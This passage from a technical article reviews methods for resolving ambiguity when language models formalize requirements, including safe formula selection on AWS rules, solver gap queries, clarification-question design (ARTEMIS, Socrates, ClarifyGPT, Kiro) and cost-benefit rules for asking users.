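If the judging model wrongly rejects a move to a weaker formula, safety isn't affected, because the search stops early and returns a formula that is stricter than necessary. Only a wrongly approved move can produce a formula that lets violations through. Acar and Goldweber prove that the results are safe if the judging model never approves a false check, however poor the candidates are. They verified their proofs with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The proofs don't establish that any actual language model meets this condition.

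### The logging rule

One example is a rule for Amazon API Gateway, a service that receives requests from the internet and passes them to a company's programs. A stage is a deployed version of an interface (API), and its methods are the kinds of request it accepts. The rule requires logging for all methods in a stage and counts the stage as non-compliant if logging is not enabled.

Ten formalizations of this rule fell into four groups, with a semantic entropy of 1.85 bits. Let M mean that the stage has at least one method, and L that every method it has keeps a log. From strongest to weakest, the groups were:

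| Group | Samples | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | M ∧ L |
| 2 | 4 | M implies L |
| 3 | 1 | weaker than group 2 |
| 4 | 2 | weaker than group 3 |

Majority vote selects group 2, which lets a stage with no methods pass. Group 1 rejects such a stage.

The downward search starts at group 1. Moving to group 2 would additionally allow stages without methods, and nothing in the rule or its context establishes that these comply, so the search stops and φ↓ is M ∧ L. The upward search climbs from group 4 to group 2. To reach group 1, the rule would have to guarantee that every stage has a method, which it does not. So φ↑ is "M implies L", and the gap is:

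(M implies L) ∧ ¬(M ∧ L) ∧ context = ¬M ∧ context

The two formulas differ only for a stage with no methods, which satisfies one and violates the other. A stage that has methods satisfies both formulas if every method keeps a log and violates both if any method doesn't. The entropy of 1.85 bits indicates that the samples disagree, and the gap formula identifies the disputed case.

According to Acar and Goldweber, a stage with no logging configured is a violation on AWS, so group 1 is the intended reading. The majority's choice, group 2, is the literal reading of the rule's first sentence, because in logic "every method keeps a log" is true of a stage with no methods. AWS's *api-gw-execution-logging-enabled*, the documentation page for this check, also sets a condition on the logging level but does not mention stages without methods, so a reader of either text would have to know what AWS intends.

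### The email requirement

The earlier solver queries showed that reading A (r > 10 implies ask, where r covers the past 60 minutes) is stronger than reading B (c > 10 implies ask, where c covers the clock hour). An agent that obeys A also obeys B, so A is safe to enforce whichever reading the operator meant, while B is safe to enforce only if the operator meant B.

For an engineer who relies on the requirement, the safe choice is the other formula, B, because it holds under either meaning. Suppose someone designs a mail server assuming A, that the agent always asks before its traffic gets heavy. If the operator meant B, the design will be wrong.

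With φ↓ = A and φ↑ = B, the gap formula is the earlier query C ∧ B ∧ ¬A, which simplifies to:

r > 10 ∧ 0 ≤ c ≤ 10 ∧ ¬ask

If the operator meant B, enforcing A makes the agent ask some unnecessary questions. For example, an agent that sends six emails at 13:55 and five at 14:05 has to ask, although it has sent only five in the current clock hour.

### Readings with no order between them

Often neither reading is stronger. Suppose a third formalization counts recipients instead of emails: "m > 10 implies ask", where m is the number of recipients since the full hour. An agent that sends one message to 15 people violates this formula but not A. An agent that sends 12 single-recipient emails in 60 minutes, six of them since the full hour, violates A but not this formula. Enforcing either one alone is unsafe if the operator meant the other. Joining them with "and" gives a formula that is safe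 under both meanings:

(r > 10 or m > 10) implies ask

The search as implemented would not find this formula because it chooses only among the sampled candidates. It also starts from all the strongest groups without checking that they guarantee the requirement, so it would accept both A and the recipient formula. The engineer can avoid both problems by adding the joined formula to the candidates and having the judging model check every starting point.

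Acar and Goldweber illustrate unordered candidates with the rule that all requests to a payment service must be authenticated, in a context that demands two independent layers of protection. One candidate requires a signed token and mutual TLS, where the client and server identify themselves with certificates. Another requires mutual TLS and an approved network address. Either combination is sufficient, so φ↓ accepts both. φ↑ requires only mutual TLS, so the gap between φ↓ and φ↑ contains systems that combine mutual TLS with some other second layer. The open question is whether another second layer would also be acceptable.

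In this example, the judging model approves the doubtful claim that two layers of protection guarantee mutual TLS. A service that checks a signed token and the network address has two layers but no mutual TLS. If the rule allows such a service, φ↑ is too strong, and the method classifies the service as a violation instead of placing it in the gap. A wrongly approved step can therefore hide an ambiguity as well as produce an unsafe formula.

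### Results on 64 AWS rules

Acar and Goldweber tested the method on 64 rules for 20 types of AWS resource, such as virtual servers and databases. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten formalizations of each rule, using a background description that a model had compiled from technical documentation. For 44 rules, all ten were equivalent. On the other 20, an expert judged each method's choice after deploying configurations that followed the rule and ones that broke it:

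| Method of selection | Matches the expert's formula | Safe but stricter | Unsafe | Rejects every candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Model selects from the full list | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Ordered search | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Same judging model without the order | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

In the second method, a model sees all ten candidates at once and picks the one most consistent with the rest. In the last, the judging model checks separately whether each candidate guarantees the rule, and the program returns the weakest one that passes. With perfect judgments, this would give the same result as the ordered search, but its result was unsafe in 5 cases, and in 3 cases the judging model approved a formula while rejecting a stronger one that implies it. Judging a small difference between two formulas was evidently easier than judging a whole formula against a sentence.

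The ordered search did better than this last method partly because it assumes, without checking, that the strongest candidates are sufficient, so it cannot reject every candidate. That assumption did no harm in these 20 cases, but it means that the two methods did not check the same things.

The comparison omits a simpler method, which is to always choose the strongest group. Any formula that implies a safe formula is itself safe, so wherever one group was stronger than all the others, this method would have been as safe as the search. The search's advantage in those cases is that its formula is no stricter than necessary. This is valuable, since the search matched the expert's formula 18 times out of 20, but it is not the benefit that the comparison with majority vote suggests. Majority vote was also at a disadvantage because it chose without the background description.

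With only 20 cases, a method that makes an unsafe choice 14 percent of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of making none. The results also cover only rules whose formalizations disagreed. For the other 44, all methods return the same formula, and the paper does not report how many of those formulas were correct, so the table would not show a mistake that all ten samples shared.

The judging model made few detectable errors. Acar and Goldweber used the expert's formulas to check the 30 moves the model had approved. The solver confirmed 22, found one wrong and could not decide seven because they depended on facts stated only in English. The wrong approval concerned a rule about encryption keys. The model had checked one program at a time and missed a configuration in which a second program broke the rule. The error did not affect the final selection.

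### The larger study

To get more cases, Acar and Goldweber created two altered versions of each of the 64 rules. With the originals, this made 192 statements, of which 176 had valid formalizations and 152 had valid formalizations that disagreed. Judged against the ordered search's own results, majority vote chose too weak a formula for 24 percent of the 152 statements, and the model that selects from the list did so for 22 percent.

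These percentages are weaker evidence than the expert's judgments because the ordered search passes its own test by definition, and the test does not penalize formulas for being too strict. A formula that joins all the candidates with "and" passes for each of the 152 statements, even if it forbids nearly everything.

A language model reviewed the ordered search's selections for errors, and Acar and Goldweber inspected the 13 it flagged. In 10 of these cases, none of the candidates was strong enough to guarantee the rule. The search should have reported this, but it doesn't check its starting points, so it returned a formula that was too weak. The other three were confirmed errors by the judging model. The paper reports 98 percent safe selections (149 of 152), treating the 10 cases as if the search had returned no formula. If the weak formulas it returned are counted as unsafe, the figure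 is 139 of 152, or 91 percent. Both figures are upper limits because nobody inspected the selections that the reviewing model did not flag.

Two of the three errors concern the same rule, which requires a setting to be "ENABLED" so that data is encrypted in transit. The selected formula also accepted "enabled" in lowercase, which does not turn encryption on. The third error concerns a rule that requires a particular entry point for program code written directly into the configuration and ends with "(Node.js and Python only)". The judging model interpreted these words as limiting the rule to programs in those two languages, so its formula let programs in other languages pass. AWS accepts such inline code only in those two languages, so a configuration can satisfy the formula and still fail to deploy. Acar and Goldweber call the model's reading "textually defensible", so this was a real ambiguity,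 and the judging model settled it without reporting it, which is the kind of silent choice the method is meant to handle.

The formalizations disagreed for 31.2 percent of the rules in the first study and 86.4 percent of the statements in the second. Acar and Goldweber attribute the increase to the prompt. In the first study, the model produced ten independent samples, while in the second it was asked once for ten distinct formalizations. The prompt is a likely cause, but the second study also left out the background descriptions, and two thirds of its statements were altered rules, some of them deliberately weakened. Separating these causes would require running both prompts on the same rules with the same background.

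Majority vote is also nearly meaningless here because the model was asked for distinct formalizations. In 33 of the 152 cases, two or more groups tied for the largest, and in 14 of those all the groups were the same size.

### How far the evidence reaches

The same model wrote the formalizations, judged the moves and reviewed the selections, so a misreading could pass through all three stages. The study was also done at Amazon Web Services, on rules for Amazon's own products. The expert therefore had an unusually good standard of correctness, since many of the rules state what a configuration needs to deploy, which the expert could test by deploying one. The email requirement can't be tested this way, because only the operator knows what "within an hour" was supposed to mean.

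There is less evidence for the gap formula than for the choice of a safe formula. Among the 20 cases with an expert's judgment, the solver found the gap empty in 13 and could not decide in 7. The undecided cases are usually the ones where a question would be most useful. The solver cannot decide a gap that depends on context that exists only in English. Acar and Goldweber have not tested whether questions based on the gap help users, so its value for clarification is still a conjecture.

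### When a stronger formula is not safer

A stronger formula is safer only with respect to the requirement it formalizes. Suppose asking the operator also means waiting for an answer, and the agent has to warn ten employees about a gas leak. It has sent six emails since 13:50, and at 14:05 it starts sending the warnings one by one. Under reading B, it can send all ten. Under reading A, the fifth warning is the eleventh email within 60 minutes, so the agent has to stop and wait while half of the employees remain uninformed. If failing to act can cause harm, the engineer has to write a requirement that covers this too, and the cautious reading of one requirement may then violate the other.

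Requirements with a condition can cause a similar problem. For example, a controller may have to keep the level in a tank below a limit as long as the inflow is normal. The most cautious version seems to combine a strict limit with a broad definition of normal inflow, but there may be no pump that could satisfy it. Acar and Goldweber acknowledge that a strong guarantee combined with a weak assumption may be impossible to implement, and that running their searches on the two parts separately is not sound.

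Cautious readings can also contradict each other. Suppose the operator adds a second requirement:

> The agent must not ask the operator unless it has sent more than 10 emails within an hour.

Its two readings are "ask implies r > 10" and "ask implies c > 10". This time, the clock hour gives the stronger formula, since c > 10 guarantees r > 10. Choosing the stronger formula for each requirement separately yields:

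- r > 10 implies ask
- ask implies c > 10

If r is 12 and c is 6, the first formula requires a question and the second forbids it. The agent can comply only by holding back emails so that this situation never arises. Using a solver to find a case that satisfies both formulas will not reveal the problem, because an agent that has sent no emails satisfies both. The engineer has to make the solver search for values of r and c at which neither asking nor staying silent is allowed. The solver then returns cases with r > 10 and c ≤ 10, the same emails that readings A and B disagree about.

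Using the same reading in both requirements removes the contradiction, but it no longer protects against that reading being wrong. If both requirements use the past 60 minutes, the agent asks a forbidden question when the operator meant the clock hour. If both use the clock hour, it fails to ask a required question when the operator meant the past 60 minutes. Unless the agent can hold back emails, no choice of formulas is safe under both meanings, so the operator has to say which meaning is right.

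## Turning a disagreement into a question the user can answer

A solver reports the difference between readings A and B as a list of values, such as r = 12, c = 6 and ask = false. Few operators could tell from such a list whether it matches what they meant. A person or, more often, a language model therefore has to turn the values or the formulas into a question in ordinary language. The form of the question affects how hard it is to answer and how likely the answer is to be wrong.

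### Three forms of question

An open question leaves the explaining to the user:

> What do you mean by "within an hour"?

An open question requires the operator to work out what is unclear. If they never noticed a second reading, they may reply "60 minutes", which fits both readings because an hour on the clock also lasts 60 minutes. The reply is also in ordinary language that a model has to formalize, so it can introduce a new ambiguity. But an open question suits missing details, as when ClarifySTL asks when a period of 30 seconds begins. It also lets the operator describe a meaning that none of the samples contained.

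A second form offers back-translations of the competing formulas:

> Which rule did you mean?
> (a) The agent must ask if it has sent more than 10 emails in the past 60 minutes.
> (b) The agent must ask if it has sent more than 10 emails since the start of the current clock hour.
> (c) Neither of these.

The operator only has to recognize the intended rule. This works if the back-translations are accurate and the difference between them is easy to see. If the model renders B as "more than 10 emails within the hour", the options look like paraphrases of each other. The operator may also pick (b) because clock hours sound simpler, without realizing that it allows 20 emails in 20 minutes.

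The third form is a yes-or-no question about one concrete case:

> Six emails at 10:50 and six at 11:05: must the agent ask?

The answer is yes under reading A, because the agent has sent 12 emails in the past 60 minutes, and no under reading B, because only six of them came after 11:00. The operator can answer without knowing that there are two possible rules.

But an operator may answer based on what seems sensible in that case rather than what the requirement means. Twelve emails in 15 minutes might worry an operator who wants to limit short bursts. That operator's "yes" would count in favor of A, though neither reading is right. The case also has to specify every detail that could change the answer. If one of the emails went to 15 people, an operator who counts recipients would answer differently. The solver returns counts, not sending times, so the model has to invent times that match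 them. A program should then recompute r and c from the final wording, because if the second batch moves from 11:05 to 11:55, both readings give the answer "no" and the question can't distinguish them.

An engineer can combine the last two forms by describing the case and giving a reason with each answer. The operator could then choose between "the agent must ask because all 12 emails fall within 60 minutes" and "the agent need not ask because only six came after 11:00." This question takes longer to read, but it shows the operator each rule and its consequence. An operator who has a third rule in mind can also object to the reasons given.

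### Choosing the case that splits the readings best

With more than two readings, some cases are more useful than others. Suppose the samples disagree about the hour and also about whether the limit applies to emails or to recipients. That gives four readings. The table shows whether the agent must ask under each of them:

| Case | Emails, past 60 minutes (A) | Emails, clock hour (B) | Recipients, past 60 minutes | Recipients, clock hour |
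|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Six emails at 10:50 and six at 11:05, each to one person | yes | no | yes | no |
| 2. One email to 15 people at 11:05 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 3. One email to eight people at 10:50 and another to eight people at 11:05 | no | no | yes | no |

The expected information of a question Q is the average amount by which its answer reduces the entropy:

I(Q) = H − Σₐ P(a) Hₐ

H is the entropy before the question, P(a) is the probability of answer a, and Hₐ is the entropy after that answer. The entropy formula is the same as for semantic entropy, except that pₖ is now the probability that the user means reading k.

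If the four readings are equally likely, H is 2 bits. Either answer to case 1 leaves two readings, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so the expected information is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. Case 2 also gives 1 bit. For case 3, "yes" has a probability of 1/4 and leaves one reading, while "no" has a probability of 3/4 and leaves three, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The expected information is therefore 2 − 0.75 × 1.58 ≈ 0.81 bits. Asking about cases 1 and 2 always identifies the reading. Starting with case 3 leaves three readings if the answer is "no", and one more yes-or-no question can't always separate them.

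Distinguishing four readings takes at least two yes-or-no questions. A series of q such questions has 2^q possible sequences of answers, and each reading needs its own sequence, so k readings need at least log₂ k questions, rounded up. Eight readings need three questions and 1,000 need ten. If the readings are equally likely, the average number of questions is also at least log₂ k, because the entropy of the readings is log₂ k bits and each answer removes at most one bit on average.

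This minimum is achievable only if suitable cases exist. Suppose "the agent must send its report at the start of the working day" could mean exactly 8:00, 8:30, 9:00 or 9:30. A report sent at any of these times complies with only one reading, so each "no" rules out one reading, and the operator may have to answer three questions. One multiple-choice question with four options, or one open question, would settle the matter.

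The formula also needs probabilities. Suppose A and B have 40 percent each and the two recipient readings 10 percent each. Case 1 still gives 1 bit but case 2 gives only 0.72, so case 1 should come first. But if these percentages come from a model's samples, they measure how often the model produces each reading, not how likely the operator is to have meant it. A more cautious rule ignores the percentages and picks the question that leaves the fewest readings after the least helpful answer. Under that rule, cases 1 and 2 are equally good because each leaves at most two readings, and case 3 is worse because it can leave three.

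### Halving hundreds of temporal formulas

Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Requirements Formalization*, used this cautious rule in ARTEMIS, a tool for temporal logic. Its questions present a short sequence of system states, which the user accepts or rejects. One of the requirements they tested it on says that an aircraft's control system "shall latch an autopilot pullup" when sensor values exceed their limits. The wording doesn't specify when the pullup must start or how long it must last. ARTEMIS had nine candidates for this part of the sentence, including:

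- Immediately: pullup
- At the next point: X pullup
- Eventually: F pullup

X means "in the next step", and F means "now or in some later step". Suppose the system does nothing in the first step and pulls up in every later step. This sequence violates the first formula and satisfies the other two. The tool drops the first formula if the user accepts the sequence, and the other two if the user rejects it. In the published example, three such questions reduce the nine candidates to "at the next point". Three answers can separate only eight candidates, so at least one of the nine would need a fourth question.

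ARTEMIS keeps its cases small by splitting the requirement into parts and asking about one part at a time. For example, the questions about the pullup don't include sensor limits. Across all requirements, a case had 3.3 variables on average. The user first has to confirm that the parts together contain everything in the original sentence. Mendoza and colleagues consider this effort negligible and leave it out of their count of questions.

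The evaluation compared ARTEMIS with LTLTalk, an older method in which each question is about a case that separates the two most likely formulas. Each answer is only guaranteed to eliminate one formula, so n formulas can take n − 1 questions. The test set contained 218 requirements from five collections, including requirements for a medical ventilator, an autopilot, and robots in the nuclear industry. LTLTalk needed up to 93 questions for a single requirement, and ARTEMIS at most 11. The average difference was much smaller, with ARTEMIS needing 1.7 times fewer questions overall and 2.5 times fewer for requirements with more than ten candidate formulas. ARTEMIS took longer to find its cases, averaging 19 seconds compared with 7 for LTLTalk, and its slowest run took more than 40 minutes.

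Mendoza and colleagues also argue mathematically that good halving questions exist for nearly all possible sets of candidates. Their argument gives equal weight to every combination of formulas that could share a behavior, but real candidates come from a few sentence patterns and resemble one another. The measured numbers, which follow log₂ n fairly closely, are better evidence, although a program answered the questions instead of a person. It accepted or rejected each case according to a formula that an expert had written.

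### When the right reading is not on the list

In a separate test, Mendoza and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash generate up to 1,000 candidates for each requirement, stopping once one was equivalent to a formula that experts considered plausible. For 31 of the 218 requirements (14 percent), no candidate matched such a formula. They therefore added the experts' formulas to the candidates for the comparison with LTLTalk. This isn't possible in real use, because the missing formula is the one the tool is meant to find.

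If none of the candidate formulas is right, questions that halve the set won't reveal it. Suppose the samples contain only readings A and B, but the operator wants to limit recipients in the past 60 minutes. The tool asks about six emails at 10:50 and six at 11:05, each to one person. The operator truthfully answers yes, and the tool settles on A. The agent may then send one message to 15 people without asking. More questions of the same kind wouldn't help, because each one divides the remaining formulas. At least one formula survives every answer, so the tool always ends with one.

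A multiple-choice question therefore has to include "none of these". If the operator chooses it, the engineer can ask an open question and have the model formalize the requirement again using the answer. After a series of yes-or-no questions, the tool should describe the remaining formula in words and let the operator reject it. ARTEMIS could do this easily because it writes its candidates in a restricted form of English with a fixed translation into temporal logic. The tool should also show a few new cases with the description, including some on which the earlier candidates all agreed. In the email example, one such case is a single message to 15 people, which A and B both allow the agent to send without asking, though the operator would object.

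The option won't catch every missing reading, because someone who doesn't notice how the listed rules differ from their own will probably choose the closest one.

### Multiple-choice questions with real users

*Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents Socrates, a tool that asks multiple-choice questions to find the program a user wants. Each question describes a type of input and offers different results. For a program that transforms tables, Socrates might ask what the output should contain if several rows belong to the same user: one row per user, one row per user and date, or one row per original record.

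Socrates starts from a set of candidate programs that fit two examples of the desired behavior. It builds each question in four steps:

1. Find a condition on the input under which as many pairs of programs as possible give different results.
2. Group the programs by what they do under that condition, and merge the groups into at most four of roughly equal size.
3. Find a short logical description that separates each group from the others.
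4. Have GPT-4o translate the condition and the descriptions into English.

After the user answers, Socrates keeps only the programs in the chosen group and repeats the process until all remaining programs are equivalent. It scores a question by the share of programs that even the least helpful answer eliminates:

1 − (size of the largest group ÷ number of programs)

Cases 1 and 2 of the email example would score 1/2 and case 3 would score 1/4. A question that listed all four readings separately would score 3/4, but it would take longer to read. Socrates subtracts a penalty for complicated conditions and answers, because even a question that splits the candidates perfectly is useless if the user can't understand it. When Barnaby and colleagues made it use any condition that separates two programs instead of searching for a good one, the questions became simpler but the user had to answer about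 twice as many.

They tested Socrates on 157 tasks in four domains. JSON is a text format for nested data.

| Domain | Tasks | Candidate programs (average) | Questions (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transforming tables | 80 | 50 | 4.4 |
| Transforming JSON data | 15 | 96 | 5.6 |
| Editing batches of images | 37 | 1,096 | 4.1 |
| Searching for images | 25 | 319 | 4.0 |

Socrates found the right program in every task. Earlier methods, in which the user gives the correct output for a chosen input, succeeded in 76 to 86 percent of tasks. Most of their failures occurred because they stop when the remaining programs agree on a fixed set of inputs, even though those programs can differ on others. Socrates compares programs by logical analysis with the solver Z3, but only up to a fixed number of loop repetitions, so Barnaby and colleagues also checked the final programs by hand.

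The perfect score depends on two conditions: the right program was always among the candidates, and a program with access to the intended result answered every question correctly. One published sample question ends with "none of the above", but Socrates requires the options to cover every candidate together. That option therefore seems to stand for the remaining candidates, not for a program missing from the list.

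Barnaby and colleagues also tested the questions on 18 computer science students. Each participant read a short description of a task, saw one example, and answered questions from Socrates or an earlier method. They answered 88.5 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 64.1 percent of the questions that required them to produce an output. Both types took just under a minute on average. The difference in accuracy was smallest for tables (94 versus 87 percent) and largest for image search (92 versus 58 percent), where participants had to find small or half-hidden objects in a photo.

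This doesn't show that multiple-choice questions are better than yes-or-no questions about a case, and no study discussed here compares the two directly. Participants in the comparison condition had to write out a whole table or mark every relevant object in an image, and some of their errors were miscounts. A yes-or-no question, such as whether the agent must ask after 12 emails, takes much less work to answer.

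Even 88.5 percent accuracy is low for a method that never reconsiders an answer, because one wrong choice permanently eliminates the right program. If errors are independent and a user answers the average number of questions, the chance of getting every answer right is about 75 percent for tables and 25 percent for JSON data. Barnaby and colleagues report accuracy per question, but not how many participants ended up with the right program. By the same calculation, an ARTEMIS user who judges 95 percent of cases correctly has a 57 percent chance of answering 11 questions without an error.

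The most efficient series of questions is also the most vulnerable to a wrong answer, because no answer can be checked against another. An engineer can add a question or two as a check, for example by presenting a new case on which the chosen reading and the closest alternative differ. For the email requirement, this case could be nine emails at 13:40 and three at 14:10. If the operator's answer doesn't match the chosen reading, the operator either made a mistake or has another rule in mind.

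### ClarifyGPT and the source of the answers

In *ClarifyGPT*, Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023) brought the idea of generating questions from disagreement between samples to code generation. They knew of only one earlier paper on unclear requirements in code generation, which retrieved questions about missing operations from a prepared collection. ClarifyGPT samples several programs for the same description and runs them on automatically generated inputs. If all the outputs match, it returns one of the programs. Otherwise, it groups the programs by their outputs, takes one from each group, and prompts the model to analyze how they differ and ask about the cause. For "write a function to sort a list of elements", it asks whether the order should be ascending or descending. ClarifyGPT adds the answers to the description, and the model then writes the final program.

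The comparison is weaker than a solver's because it covers only the generated inputs. The questions also depend heavily on worked examples in the prompt. GPT-4's average success rate on four sets of programming problems rose from 68.0 to 75.8 percent with three examples per prompt, but only to 68.6 percent without examples.

In the human evaluation, ClarifyGPT flagged 140 of 427 problems and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each flagged problem. Ten people with at least three years of Python experience answered the questions, three per problem. GPT-4 solved 71.0 percent of the 427 problems without questions and 80.8 percent with the participants' answers. GPT-Engineer, a tool that asks about every problem, reached 73.8 percent. This suggests that it is better to ask only when the samples disagree, and to base the question on the disagreement, than to always ask.

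The participants had not written the problems, so Mu and colleagues gave them test cases with expected outputs to show what was intended, then used the same tests to check whether the final program was correct. A participant who saw that the expected list began with the largest number could answer "descending" without any intention of their own. Some of the improvement may therefore come from passing on information about the tests, and the study has no condition in which the model receives the tests directly and asks nothing. The evaluation shows that people can understand the questions and that a model can use their replies, but not whether the author of a requirement, who has no such tests, would know the answer.

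Mu and colleagues also used a simulated user, a language model that received the questions and the same test cases. This allows a rare comparison between human and simulated answers on the same problems:

| Problem set | No questions | Simulated answers | Human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP-sanitized | 71.0% | 78.7% | 80.8% |
| MBPP-ET (same problems, stricter tests) | 51.5% | 58.5% | 60.2% |

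Simulated answers produced about four fifths of the improvement that human answers did. Mu and colleagues conclude that the simulation is a good substitute for people, which may be true for this task. But the model and the human participants took their answers from the same test cases, so the small difference indicates that a model can read answers from test cases almost as well as an experienced programmer. It provides little evidence about users who misunderstand the question, have never considered the case, or change their minds after seeing it.

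Simulated users can't reveal such problems if they always know the intended meaning and apply it consistently. The programs that answered for Socrates and ARTEMIS never made a mistake, so their results measure whether the questions would identify the right candidate if the user were perfect. A method that fails this test will fail with people too, but the results are only an upper limit on how well the methods would work with people. The students who used Socrates also learned the intended task from a description, so even their 88.5 percent measures how well people apply a meaning they have been given.

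### When a model picks the answer

Some products already turn disagreements between formalizations into questions. Kiro is a coding tool that writes requirements before it writes code. According to Kiro's *Requirements analysis*, its maker's account, the tool samples several formalizations of each requirement, groups them with a solver and computes the semantic entropy. Two adjustable thresholds determine what happens next:

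- If the entropy is low, Kiro uses the formula from the largest group.
- If it is high, Kiro discards the formulas, and the requirement needs rewording.
- If it is in between, Kiro works out where the two largest groups differ and asks the user about it.

Each question Kiro asks has two answers, where A keeps the requirement as it is and B changes it in a specific way. For a requirement to "remove the record" of a property, Kiro asks whether the record should be deleted entirely (A) or hidden from users but retained (B). It uses the same format for other problems, such as conflicting rules or situations that no rule covers. Kiro also generates scenarios that the requirements allow or forbid, has a model select the surprising ones, and asks the user to confirm them.

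Two options are quick to read, but the format has no "none of these" option and leaves out any third reading. Option A, "Keep as-is: the record is gone", also suggests that the sentence already has this meaning, although the samples disagreed about that. A hurried user may choose A just to avoid a change. According to the maker, a model rewrites the affected requirements after the user answers. It should do this for answer A too, because otherwise the next reader of "remove the record" has to choose between the same two readings.

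The thresholds can also hide readings from the user. If nine of ten samples use the clock hour and one uses the past 60 minutes, the entropy is 0.47 bits. If the lower threshold is 0.5 bits, Kiro would adopt the clock hour without asking. The four equally frequent readings in the earlier example have an entropy of 2 bits. If the upper threshold is 1.5 bits, Kiro would treat that requirement as impossible to formalize reliably, although two simple questions would settle it. The account doesn't give the threshold values or report how often the questions are justified or the answers correct.

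The user can also let a language model choose between A and B. This saves an interruption, but it undermines the reason for asking because, according to the account, there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". A model can rule out an answer that contradicts another requirement, or find the answer elsewhere in the document. If the document doesn't contain the answer, the model can only choose the reading it rates more plausible, and it may well have the same default as the model that wrote the formalizations.

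For the email requirement, such a model might choose the clock hour and rewrite the sentence to say "since the last full hour". As with VeriMed's rewrites, new formalizations would then agree even if the operator had meant something else, and readers could no longer tell from the new wording that the original was ambiguous. If a model picks the answer, the tool should at least keep the original sentence and the rejected reading, and mark the answer as the model's so that a person can review it.

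## Deciding when a question is worth the user's time

Even a well-written question takes time to answer, and a tool that finds a second reading in nearly every sentence will produce more questions than anyone will answer carefully. An engineer therefore needs a rule for choosing which questions to ask, based partly on an estimate of how long each will take to answer.

### What a question costs

The cost has several parts, and the evidence for them is uneven:

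| Cost | Evidence from clarification tools |
|---|---|
| Number of questions | Measured: 3.7 rounds per requirement for ClarifySTL on DeepSTL, 2.85 questions per flagged problem for ClarifyGPT |
| Time per answer | Measured for Socrates: just under a minute |
| Expertise | Recorded but not compared: participants were programmers, computer science students or people who write temporal logic |
| Interruption | Asserted |
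| Habituation to false alarms | Asserted |
| Computing | Partly measured: ARTEMIS took 19 seconds on average to find its cases |

When a question interrupts other work, the user needs time to get back into that work as well as time to answer. People who have seen many pointless questions also stop reading them properly, which is called habituation. Researchers in other fields have long studied both effects, but the tests of clarification tools described so far measured neither. Participants in those tests had sat down to answer questions and had no other work to return to. Kiro's maker says the tool produces a small number of questions that the user can answer quickly, but gives no figures for the number or the time.

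### A rule for when to ask

Asking is worthwhile if the expected benefit exceeds the cost:

p × f × L > c

Here p is the chance that the chosen reading is wrong, f is the chance that the answer corrects it, L is the loss if the wrong reading stays, and c is the cost of the question. L and c have to be in the same unit, such as dollars.

The low-stakes requirement "The agent must archive newsletters after a day" is ambiguous because "a day" could mean 24 hours after arrival or the end of the calendar day. Suppose the agent's reading has a 40 percent chance of being wrong, asking would correct a wrong reading 90 percent of the time, and a wrong reading would cost the operator $2 in time spent searching for newsletters. The expected benefit of asking is 0.4 × 0.9 × $2 = $0.72. If the question takes a minute of the operator's time, worth $1, the agent should not ask.

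The requirements for the dialysis machine, a safety-critical case, left the air limit unclear at a blood flow of exactly 200 mL/min. Suppose the chosen limit has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, and a wrong limit has an expected loss of $1 million. A specialist needs an hour to answer, which costs $200, and has an 80 percent chance of fixing an error. The expected benefit of asking is 0.02 × 0.8 × $1,000,000 = $16,000, so the engineer should ask. The question would pay for itself even if the chance of error were only 0.025 percent. Nobody can estimate the chance of error that precisely, so at these stakes the engineer should ask about every disagreement that the wording does not settle. Enforcing the stricter limit would reduce the expected loss and make an immediate answer less necessary.

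Each false alarm incurs c and brings no benefit. If false alarms make the user careless, they also lower f for the questions that matter.

The rule also leaves something out, because an answer can replace a correct reading with a wrong one. If g is the chance that the answer overturns a correct reading, the condition becomes:

p × f × L − (1 − p) × g × L > c

In the Socrates study, participants answered 88.5 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Suppose there are two readings and the user picks the wrong one 11.5 percent of the time, whichever is right. Then asking helps only if the default is wrong more than 11.5 percent of the time. If the default is wrong 2 percent of the time, accepting the user's answers raises the error rate from 2 to 11.5 percent, and a larger L increases the damage. One remedy is to overturn the default only if the user gives the same answer to a second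 question in a different form. If errors on the two questions were independent, this would bring the error rate slightly below 2 percent.

### Where the chance of error comes from

When p is estimated from the samples, full agreement among them does not mean the translation is correct. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SCP-NL2TL* by having GPT-5.2 translate instructions into signal temporal logic after seeing 20 examples. They drew five samples per instruction and compared the results with reference formulas. The translations were wrong 37.5 percent of the time when all the samples agreed and 77.8 percent of the time when they disagreed. Between 42 and 55 percent of all translations were wrong, depending on difficulty, which implies that roughly 60 percent of the errors came from instructions on which all the samples agreed.

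Some of these errors come from the benchmark, which contains 114 instructions that appear with conflicting reference formulas. A translation can count as wrong because the reference follows another reading. These errors still matter for p, because an operator may also have meant the other reading. An engineer who asks only about disagreements treats p as zero whenever the formalizations agree, even though it may be more than a third in those cases.

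### Base rates

Most detectors are tested on collections where about half of the sentences are unclear, but the share may be far lower in a real requirements document. Suppose 30 of a document's 200 requirements are ambiguous, and two hypothetical detectors check it. The first flags 90 percent of the ambiguous requirements and 10 percent of the clear ones, roughly what ClarifySTL's detector achieved on its own test set. The second flags 55 percent of the ambiguous requirements and 45 percent of the clear ones, which is close to guessing.

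| | First detector | Second detector |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous requirements flagged (of 30) | 27 | 16.5 |
| Clear requirements flagged (of 170) | 17 | 76.5 |
| Questions in total | 44 | 93 |
| Precision in this document | 61% | 18% |
| Precision on a balanced test set | 90% | 55% |

If π is the share of requirements that are ambiguous, r the detector's recall and a its false alarm rate, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)a)

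On a balanced test set, π is 0.5, and ambiguous and clear requirements count equally. In this document, π is 0.15, so there are almost six clear requirements for every ambiguous one. The detector's error rates are the same, but even a low false alarm rate now produces many false alarms. If only 10 of the 200 requirements were ambiguous, the first detector's precision would fall to 32 percent.

If each answer takes a minute, the first detector takes 44 minutes of the user's time and finds an ambiguity every 1.6 minutes. The second takes 93 minutes and finds one every 5.6 minutes. Asking about 93 requirements picked at random would find about 14 ambiguities, only two or three fewer than the second detector.

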